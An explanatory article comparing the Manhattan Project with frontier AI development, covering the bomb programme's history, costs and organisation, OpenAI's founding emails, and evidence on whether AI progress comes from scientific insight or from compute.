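# The Manhattan Project analogy for AI development: research teams, successor systems and control

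## What was the Manhattan Project, and why is AI development compared with it?

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to the end of 1946, and in August 1945 it supplied the two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At its peak it employed 130,000 people, according to Fehner and Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2012), a short history from the US Department of Energy. The name has since become shorthand for any large, urgent effort to make a new technology work. People who build, govern or worry about artificial intelligence now use it, in different senses, for the work of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models.

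### The bomb programme

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, which happens when a neutron (an uncharged particle) hits the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it. Each split releases a minute amount of energy along with more neutrons, and if enough of those split other nuclei, a chain reaction begins. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that the process must be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude, a factor larger than a one followed by twenty zeros. Operators of a nuclear reactor hold the chain reaction steady and draw off heat, but an uncontrolled chain reaction can produce an enormous explosion.

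Very few materials can be used to make an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fissile material* limits that term to materials whose nuclei can split after capturing a slow neutron, and the Manhattan Project relied on two of them, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so chemical processes can't separate it. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium spends time in a reactor, and chemists can then separate it. For a bomb-maker, fissile material therefore means either plutonium or enriched uranium, which has a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. Producing fissile material was the most expensive part of the project.

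Physicists did the early lobbying. In August 1939, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Roosevelt set up a committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources, and the American effort lacked direction for most of the next three years. Then the Army Corps of Engineers took over. It named its new organisation the Manhattan Engineer District, after the location of its headquarters, and put Leslie Groves, who soon became a brigadier general, in command.

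Groves chose three main sites, described in the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, engineers worked on three methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in very large reactors. Los Alamos, on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, was the bomb-design laboratory, directed by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Films and biographies focus on Los Alamos, but its population reached only about 6,000, while Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents by 1945.

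The main dates, most of them from a timeline by the National Park Service, are these:

- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin.
- **October 1939:** Roosevelt's uranium committee meets for the first time.
- **1942:** The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, on 18 June by this timeline and on 13 August according to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, a page from the Energy Department's technical information office. On 2 December Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
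- **16 July 1945:** The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, succeeds in the New Mexico desert.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. More than 200,000 people die as a direct result by the end of the year.
- **1 January 1947:** A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, takes over from the Army under a law that President Truman had signed the previous August.

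### What the AI companies make

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators want something easier to measure than capability, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* explains that they mostly define the category by the number of computing operations used in training. Compute is the usual word for computing power, whether a company uses it to train, test or run a model.

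Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which makes the weights worth stealing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Those policies include promises to guard the weights more closely as models become more dangerous. Neither computing power nor weights correspond exactly to fissile material. Computing power is scarce and expensive, as enriched uranium was, but running a model does not use up its weights, and a thief can copy them like any other file.

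Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers train it further to shape its skills and conduct. According to the second International AI Safety Report, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training (quoted in barnoldlaw's legal blog post *AI Safety*, 2026).

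### A team, a state programme and a warning

OpenAI began as a proposal for "a Manhattan Project for AI", which Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk headed Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting the project, and believed he could get "many of the top ~50" researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange came out in the lawsuit between the two men, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with the emails that followed.

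By 24 June the plan had shrunk to a group of seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, with room to expand. Altman had taken from the Manhattan Project the idea of gathering exceptional people ahead of a feared rival. He left out the Army, the factories and government ownership, though he promised to comply with regulation and support it. His co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained the reasoning in February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old. He told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which top people produce, and that massive computing clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role".

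Nearly ten years after Altman's email, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the comparison differently, to describe a national effort. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said at a news conference at Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first, according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. He was talking about energy supply, government laboratories and rivalry between great powers, and said little about a small group of brilliant researchers. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* quotes a later post in which he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project". According to the Department of Energy, he invoked the bomb programme again at the launch of the Genesis Mission, a federal scheme for using AI in science.

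At the event that brought Wright to Oak Ridge, more than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out frontier models on research problems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies taking part. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, stood beside Wright at the news conference. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Brockman speaks of putting "our advanced technology" into the hands of the country's scientists. OpenAI had built the technology, and the government's scientists were its users. Groves also bought from companies and hired them to run the Manhattan Project's plants, but the bomb never belonged to them.

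The third use of the comparison is as a warning, and the best statement of it predates OpenAI. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, observed that someone called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week. The causes he lists range from cancer and fusion power to cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, but do not include AI. He also searched Google's collection of digitised books for phrases calling for a new Manhattan Project, and found them rare during the Cold War and increasingly common after the Soviet Union fell.

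He complains that people who ask for another Manhattan Project have forgotten what the first was like. Officials ran it in secrecy and deliberately hid it from Congress. They paid for the early work out of the president's discretionary funds and let the cost grow to several times the estimate. The bomb was first meant to deter Germany from using one of its own, but almost everyone involved came to assume they would use it, and the target changed from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy, and hardly anyone thought carefully about what would come afterwards. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies got deep into the project.

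Some of the AI cases don't match how the Manhattan Project began. Wellerstein points out that nobody could have called publicly for an atomic bomb project, because security officers would have silenced them. Well-connected insiders brought it about by lobbying in private. In that respect, Altman's email, which became public only because of a lawsuit, is closer to the original than a Cabinet secretary's public remarks.

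Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only in response to a threat on the scale of the feared Nazi bomb. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. He notes that the Germans never committed the resources for a real production programme, and Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, judges that they were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The fear was wrong, but it was reasonable in 1939, when there was no way to tell from the outside whether it was correct. Anyone who justifies a crash programme in AI by a rival's progress could be right or could be making the same mistake.

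In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds nuclear comparisons throughout discussions of AI, from a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to Wright's remarks, and she says in her subtitle that they are steering policy off course. She does find the comparison useful in one respect, because the head of an AI company decides more or less alone whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions, much as an American president decides alone whether to launch nuclear weapons. But the model's harm would come later, through users its maker has never met, rather than directly as a warhead's does.

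Ord still thinks the comparison is useful, mainly because the bomb is such a well-documented case. All five of the major powers he considers tried to build one during the war, under different conditions, and only one succeeded, which gives some idea of which obstacles were hard. He asks readers to treat the history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. He also expected differences: new technologies such as AI were not weapons, companies would probably do more of the work than governments, and with no total war in prospect he hoped there would be no arms race. He was right about companies, but his hope about the race looks more doubtful given how Wright was talking a little over two years later.

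### Three claims inside the comparison

Altman and Wright draw on a popular story about the bomb, and Wellerstein disputes it. The story contains three claims, and each can be true or false independently of the others, both for the bomb and for AI.

The first claim is that a small group of scientists makes the core breakthrough, meaning the result that first shows how to make a new kind of device or system work. Altman assumes this when he refers to the "top ~50." Wellerstein disputes it even for the bomb, saying that most of the effort went into engineering and construction. For AI, the claim would be false if the decisive results came from spending more on compute, or from so many groups at once that no single team could take credit.

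According to the analogy, once the first version works, engineers take over the follow-on engineering, which means making it reliable, producing it in quantity and improving it. The AI counterpart is the successor model, which builds on the methods, data, code or weights of an earlier model. This division between inventors and engineers is too simple if the later weapons needed breakthroughs of their own, or if the original scientists stayed on to design them. The growing importance of post-training raises a similar doubt about AI, since it is not obvious whether a new post-training method counts as science or engineering.

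The last claim, that control passes from the scientists to the state, fits the dates poorly. The Army was running the project three years before there was a bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission took control from soldiers in 1947. The scientists had lost it earlier or never had it.

Control of progress here means the power to set the direction of the work, to supply or withhold its inputs, to stop it, and to decide how to use its results. Different people can hold these powers. Szilard and Einstein could propose a direction in 1939, but Roosevelt had the money and at first gave little. In 1945, a group of the project's scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion about using the bomb, but Wellerstein writes that the people in charge never took their proposals seriously.

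OpenAI's founders faced the same division of powers early on, though no government was involved. Under Altman's plan of June 2015, five governors, including himself and Musk, would decide how the technology was used when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Control over inputs, such as funding, was a separate question. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the company structure under negotiation could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do). Musk replied that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the two men firmly committed to staying, according to the court record reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman's first email had begun with his belief that nobody had the power to stop AI development altogether.

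## How much of the bomb was a scientific breakthrough, and how much of AI is?

It is hard to test the claim that a small group of scientists makes the core breakthrough without estimating how much of the work was breakthrough. Ord offers a rough method. He divides what the bomb needed into "insight", where very talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where large amounts of money or less skilled labour can produce steady progress. He admits that the two overlap, but the division still separates work that a rich government could speed up by spending from work that had to wait for an idea.

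### What the bomb needed

Ord says that to build the bomb, a country needed the basic concepts, a major political commitment and a bomb programme using either uranium-235 or plutonium. He grades these steps by difficulty, starting with those that almost any major power could manage within a year. His top grade, "extreme", covers both many years of scientific enquiry around the world and the largest industrial project anyone had ever undertaken. His descriptions make most of the steps easy to classify as insight or grind, though he doesn't classify them that way himself.

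| Step | Insight or grind? | Public before the Army took over in 1942? |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | Insight | Yes, from January 1939 |
| Chain reaction | Insight, but easy after fission | Yes, in *Nature*, in March and April 1939 |
| Political commitment | Neither; it took lobbying | No |
| Natural uranium | Grind | Not a research question |
| Idea of a workable uranium bomb | Insight | No |
| Separating uranium-235 | Grind, on an enormous scale | Partly; one method adapted an existing instrument |
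| Idea of a plutonium bomb | Insight | Partly; a 1940 American paper described neptunium, which decays into plutonium |
| Reactor design | Insight | Partly; Soviet physicists published on graphite in 1940 |
| Building reactors, extracting plutonium | Grind, with some new chemistry | No |
| Uranium bomb design | Fairly easy engineering | No |
| Plutonium bomb design | Insight and very hard engineering | No |

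Fission was probably the hardest of the insights. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new elements. Physicists and chemists took four more years to see what had happened. Once fission was known, the chain reaction was easy by comparison. Only two people had thought of it in the six years before fission became news, but after the news three others worked it out independently within about a week. Leo Szilard tried to keep it quiet, but a French team published anyway.

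He had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite and another physicist to hold back an article about a plutonium bomb. So the most basic science was public three years before the Army took over, but much of what a government would need to act on it stayed secret.

These later insights took few resources, yet missing one could set a programme back by years. British and German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it as a reactor material. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found it and had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. For two years the Americans didn't notice that the kind of uranium bomb they had in mind would fizzle, until the British told them.

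Missing ideas also added to the engineering work. American, British and Soviet teams all tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks they could have worked during the war. If so, a good part of the money spent on Oak Ridge was needed only because nobody had yet thought of those changes.

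### Where the money went

Ord's breakdown of the cost looks like this:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, in total | 60% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| – electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| – everything else there | 10% |
| Hanford | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Air Force bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
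| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Developing the bomb cost $1.83 billion between the discovery of fission and August 1945, and about two-thirds of that went to construction. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, not counting several thousand military personnel. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at one time or another. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them, or 1 to 2 percent, were scientists.

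Science therefore accounted for 8 per cent of the bomb's cost. Ord rightly warns against reading too much into that figure. Scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce, and radar and other war work competed for them. America had many of the best ones partly because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. No country could have found many more during the war at any price, so the 8 per cent is a poor measure of how hard the insights were to get.

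Ord's report gives two figures for the programme's share of GDP at its peak, about 0.05 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The larger figure is correct. By his own account, the whole programme cost about 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP and 51 per cent of the money was spent in 1944, which makes just under 0.4 per cent for that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) also gives 0.4 per cent, but it relies on the same cost history, so it isn't independent confirmation. It puts the peak in 1946, which is hard to believe because its total of $2.2 billion leaves roughly $0.4 billion for everything after August 1945, while more than $0.9 billion was spent in 1944.

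### Does AI have settled science to build on?

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019 by Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, makes the argument more sharply. They call it a myth that the bomb was a triumph of nuclear physics. When the project began in 1942, it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and very little physics remained to be done. The problem was also well defined. The engineering was enormous, but everyone knew what it was for, and after the Trinity test everyone on the project knew they had succeeded.

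AI has neither advantage, they argue. Nobody understands the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines, and researchers don't agree on how they would recognise a general AI if they had one. Pursuing narrower goals, such as playing chess or recognising faces, would mean many separate projects, none of them comparable to Los Alamos. A crash programme works when the principles are known, so it would be a much riskier investment for AI.

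Martin and Halina are right about fission but overstate the rest. The plutonium bomb nearly failed for a scientific reason. The project's scientists discovered that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the simple kind of bomb they had planned. Ord doubts that they could have developed the alternative in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He adds that if anyone had foreseen the problem, the project might have dropped plutonium altogether. Martin and Halina mention this difficulty but classify it as an engineering problem.

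AI's record since 2017 is a better test of their argument. That year, eight researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leading design until then, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), read text in order and updated a memory as it went. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. If anything in AI counts as insight in Ord's sense, the Transformer does, although it did not come from any theory of intelligence. Google published it, much as Otto Hahn published fission, and Google's competitors built on it.

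In 2020, Jared Kaplan and nine co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws showing that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its computing power grow. This gave AI companies a reason to expect that a much bigger investment would work, which Martin and Halina thought the companies lacked. The reason is weaker than the one the Army had from physics, because the curve is only a pattern in measurements, and it predicts how well a model guesses the next word rather than what the model will be able to do.

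The 2020 result was also partly wrong, because Kaplan's group advised putting too much of any extra computing power into larger models and too little into more data. A group led by Jordan Hoffmann corrected this in 2022. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the correction improved efficiency less than tenfold over most of the relevant range. Like the mistake about graphite, the error was a bad measurement that misled capable people, but it lasted only two years because the work was public and others could check it.

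In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training the model attempts problems, often ones with answers that a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost considerably more to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, assumes that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used for the underlying model, a wide range because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure. Even 30 per cent would be far less than a tenfold increase in pretraining. OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered version of GPT than for the one before, but Epoch AI notes that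 GPT-5 was an exception.

So AI has had several breakthroughs, whereas the popular story has only one. The bomb is somewhat similar in this respect, since the hydrogen bomb later needed a new idea. Martin and Halina were right that AI has no settled theory, and I'd be surprised if anyone at the companies disagreed.

They were wrong, at least so far, to expect heavy investment to be a poor bet without it. Their point about recognising success has held up better. Nobody at Trinity needed to be told that the bomb had worked, but when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed his audience to the era of AGI, according to *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

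### Where the gains come from

According to a widely used 2024 estimate, AI researchers made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the methods of 2023 could reach the same performance as those of 2012 with 1/22,000 of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more computing power it then needs to reach the same score. Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7, but the team measured only 7.9 when they tested the changes together. Adding generous estimates from other work for better data and other improvements still left the total under 100, far below 22,000.

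Their proposed explanation is that some ideas help more at larger scale. They trained small LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each family. The error above a floor that no model can beat falls roughly as C^(−α) for LSTMs and C^(−β) for Transformers, where C is the computing power and β is the larger exponent. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's saving in computing power is proportional to C^(1−α/β). Because β is larger than α, the saving grows with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

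Extending the curves to the scale of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws accounts for another factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide them up on a logarithmic scale, where these two make up 88 per cent of the total.

The result relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or weights, and the curves extend to about a million times the computing power at which the fit begins. The two innovations still account for most of the gain when the team varies the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, but a better-tuned LSTM could narrow that gap. The team also ran no experiments on training data and looked at nothing after 2023, so the result does not cover reasoning models.

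If the finding holds, it is harder to separate insight from routine work in AI. A small group had the idea for the Transformer, but how useful it was depended on computing power, whereas expanding Oak Ridge did not make fission a better idea.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and offers an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available computing power. It also suggests that researchers may have found ideas suited to large scale because they had more and more compute to work with. With less compute, they might have found different ideas, and the experiments on past innovations can't rule that out.

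### What AI companies use their compute for

Ideas that help only at large scale are expensive to find because they can look unremarkable in small tests, which may be one reason AI companies spend so much on exploration. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of this went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

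OpenAI doesn't publish these figures. Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of documents shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Assuming three years would lower the share for final runs to about 8 per cent, and counting only the $1 billion would raise it to about 12 per cent, so the assumption makes little difference. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it.

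Denain and Wu checked the pattern against two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier ought to need less exploration, since it can learn from published work, rumours, the leaders' models, or just knowing that something is possible. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Ord similarly argues that the bomb's feasibility was one of the most important secrets, and that the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed this.

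More recent evidence is less detailed. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't separate training from research, so outsiders can't tell whether it follows OpenAI's 2024 pattern.

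The Manhattan Project spent 8 per cent of its money on science and most of the rest on making fissile material. OpenAI's balance seems to be the reverse, with only around a tenth of its research compute spent on making the models it released. The two figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's covers only research and development, and the closest thing AI has to the plants at Oak Ridge is its data centres. It also isn't obvious that thousands of trial runs count as insight, since many look like routine work done in the hope of finding one.

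### Sutskever's bet on ideas

In a February 2016 email, Sutskever bet on insight, ranking ideas from top people above massive clusters. He hedged slightly, adding that computers might also be too slow but that nobody could tell. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with Musk, along with later ones in which Sutskever had moved far from this view. OpenAI chose the emails to show why it had needed so much money, but the change in his thinking is still clear.

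By June 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that neural networks, the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been "right all along" and had needed modern hardware. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the experiments.

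The 2017 version has held up better. The Transformer and reasoning models support his belief in small numbers of very good people, but Gundlach's results suggest that the Transformer would have been far less useful without the clusters. Even in 2017, he underestimated the cost of hardware. He wrote that he had reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

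### Comparing the cost

Martin and Halina also saw a difference in funding. They thought worldwide investment in AI over several decades might reach the Manhattan Project's level, but that no single AI project was close. In September 2026, La Nación calculated that the AI industry was spending the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's entire cost, about $36 billion in today's money, every 19 days.

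The calculation holds up with newer figures. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026 at $720–740 billion, while Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts it close to $750 billion. At $730 billion a year, the four companies spend $36 billion every 18 days. The table below shows this spending as a share of the economy, assuming a round $32 trillion for American GDP in 2026.

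| Measure | Manhattan Project | Four companies, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, today's dollars | $36 billion | $730 billion | 20 |
| Peak year, today's dollars | $18 billion | $730 billion | 40 |
| Whole project, share of one year's GDP | 0.75% | 2.3% | 3 |
| Peak year, share of GDP | 0.4% | 2.3% | 6 |

The dollar ratios are about seven times the GDP ratios because adjusting for inflation removes the rise in prices but not the growth in American output. $36 billion is therefore a much smaller share of GDP today than the equivalent sum was in 1944. The exact multiple depends on the price index used.

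Even the smaller ratios overstate AI's relative size, since they compare four companies' worldwide spending with one project. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. OpenAI's $50 billion is a closer match for a single project, although some of it pays for serving customers. In dollars, it exceeds the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, but it is only about 0.16 per cent of GDP, less than half the bomb's share in 1944, the project's peak year. Share of GDP is the better measure of how much of a country's effort a project absorbs. Google and Amazon are each set to exceed that 1944 share. Fitzgerald puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at $195–205 billion and $220 billion, roughly 0.6 and 0.7 per cent of GDP, although those sums cover everything the two companies build, not only frontier AI.

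## How was the team that built the first bombs organised?

When Sam Altman sketched a start for OpenAI in June 2015, he had seven to ten people in mind. Oppenheimer similarly thought at first that six scientists might be enough for the bomb laboratory, or several hundred people counting support staff, according to *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, a study of wartime Los Alamos by Thorpe and Shapin (2000). Late in 1942 he showed Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, an organisation chart for a hundred people. Allison felt something was wrong with it and asked, more or less at random, where the shipping clerks were, and Oppenheimer replied that they weren't going to ship anything.

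By May 1945, just over 2,200 people worked in the laboratory. The population of the town around it peaked a month later at about 8,750, well above the 6,000 that other accounts give.

Most of the project's scientists probably worked outside Los Alamos. Ord takes his estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists nationwide from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which estimates that roughly a third to a half of them were at Los Alamos. That would mean 2,000 to 5,000 scientists there, but the laboratory had 2,200 workers, including clerks, librarians and telephone operators. People came and went, so the total over the whole war was higher, but the foundation's share still looks too large.

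### Groves, the companies and the university

Leslie Groves ran the whole project through the Manhattan Engineer District. Among his main industrial contractors, DuPont ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant there.

Groves asked companies such as DuPont to start before anyone could tell them what was needed. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the fissile material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they were confident only to within a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. DuPont's engineers nevertheless designed and built Hanford while the research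 was still going on.

The University of California held the contract to operate the Los Alamos laboratory, but it handled little more than business management and purchasing. Oppenheimer directed the scientific work, and an Army colonel commanded the surrounding post. Both reported to Groves, who supervised the technical programme closely by telephone, teletype and frequent visits.

Before Los Alamos opened, Oppenheimer's assistant John Manley spent the summer of 1942 travelling between research groups at eight institutions and carrying their results back to Berkeley. David Hawkins, the laboratory's official historian, wrote in a passage reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983) that the weapons work would have been impossible without one organisation in one place.

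Few people expected Oppenheimer to be good at running the Los Alamos laboratory. He had no administrative experience and no Nobel Prize, and the physicist Luis Alvarez heard one of Oppenheimer's friends say that he "couldn't run a hamburger stand". Groves also had serious doubts but couldn't find anyone better. It may have helped that Oppenheimer was happy to put the laboratory under military discipline and took the physical examination for an officer's commission.

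Oppenheimer's colleagues objected to making Los Alamos a military laboratory. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were working on radar at MIT, told him that scientists could not argue freely with people who outranked them, and threatened to stay out of the project. Oppenheimer warned that many others would stay away as well. Groves and James Conant, the science administrator who shared oversight of the laboratory, gave in but kept the option of turning it into a military installation later. Bacher's acceptance letter included a resignation that would take effect if they did so, which they never did. The scientists had some power over Groves at this stage because they were scarce and had not yet signed up.

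Los Alamos was a civilian laboratory, but by May 1945 about half of its workers were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army had set up for enlisted men with scientific or technical skills. They worked under civilian scientists. When Groves proposed putting junior officers in charge of them at the explosives sites, the chemist George Kistiakowsky objected that the officers would know no more than the men. Kistiakowsky seems to have won. The detachment's commander had by then dropped morning reveille and callisthenics.

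### The crisis of 1944

By the middle of 1943 the laboratory had four technical divisions. Oppenheimer rearranged them a year later.

| Division in 1943 | Main task | After August 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical (Hans Bethe) | Calculating how a bomb would behave | Continued under Bethe |
| Experimental Physics (Bacher) | Measuring the nuclear properties of uranium and plutonium | Split into G Division, for implosion, under Bacher, and R Division, for the gun |
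| Chemistry and Metallurgy | Purifying and working the metals | Continued |
| Ordnance and Engineering (William Parsons) | Turning the physics into a usable weapon | Kept the uranium gun; gave up staff to the new X Division, for explosives, under Kistiakowsky |

At first the laboratory put most of its effort into the gun design, which resembled an artillery piece and seemed likely to work with either uranium or plutonium. Plutonium was less familiar, so the laboratory worked mainly on a plutonium gun, which it expected to adapt easily for uranium. Oppenheimer also had a small group study implosion, a newer and much less certain method, in case the gun failed.

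Until the spring of 1944, the physicists had only tiny samples of plutonium, made in an accelerator at Berkeley. In April they received the first plutonium made in a reactor, at Oak Ridge, and found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often. In a gun-type bomb, that would start the chain reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. They kept measuring until July and got the same result.

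Uranium enrichment was also in trouble, because neither of the main methods at Oak Ridge was working well enough. According to Lenfle, the project lacked the uranium for the bomb design it had, and it had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

On 18 July Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that work on the plutonium gun should stop at once. The measurements were new and might be wrong, so he wanted to be able to restart the work at any time in the next month, with no more than a month lost. Nobody essential was to leave the project in the meantime. He then reorganised the laboratory around implosion in about two weeks. Gosling dates the reorganisation to July and Thorpe and Shapin date it to August, probably because Oppenheimer decided on it in July and the new divisions started work in August.

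He could move so quickly partly because the implosion group already existed and had made progress, helped by suggestions from John von Neumann the previous autumn. The uranium gun was also far enough along that people could be moved off it. The remaining work was still very uncertain. Gillier and Lenfle stress in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the implosion teams had to experiment without enough theory, adequate instruments or an organisation already set up for the job. By July 1945, G and X Divisions had almost 35 per cent of the laboratory's staff, and X Division alone had 16 groups.

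The laboratory probably settled the design on 28 February 1945. In March, Allison took charge of a new "Cowpuncher Committee" to oversee the final stages. Doubts about implosion were still so serious that Groves reluctantly agreed to pay for a full test. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Trinity team took people from every technical division.

The solution for uranium came from the Navy, which had been working on thermal diffusion independently of the project. Groves's advisers had passed over the method because it could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for the first stage and feeding its slightly enriched output into the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm, H. K. Ferguson, 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By spring 1945, methods that had started as competitors were being used in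 sequence. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb.

### What it cost to try everything

Management researchers call this a parallel approach, meaning that a project pursues several methods at once although success with any one would be enough. The bomb project pursued five routes to fissile material and four to a bomb design, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), a blog post on research by Lenfle and Christoph Loch. Conant explained in the spring of 1942 that all the methods looked equally promising, so dropping some might mean unknowingly "betting on the slower horse". Groves thought that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both.

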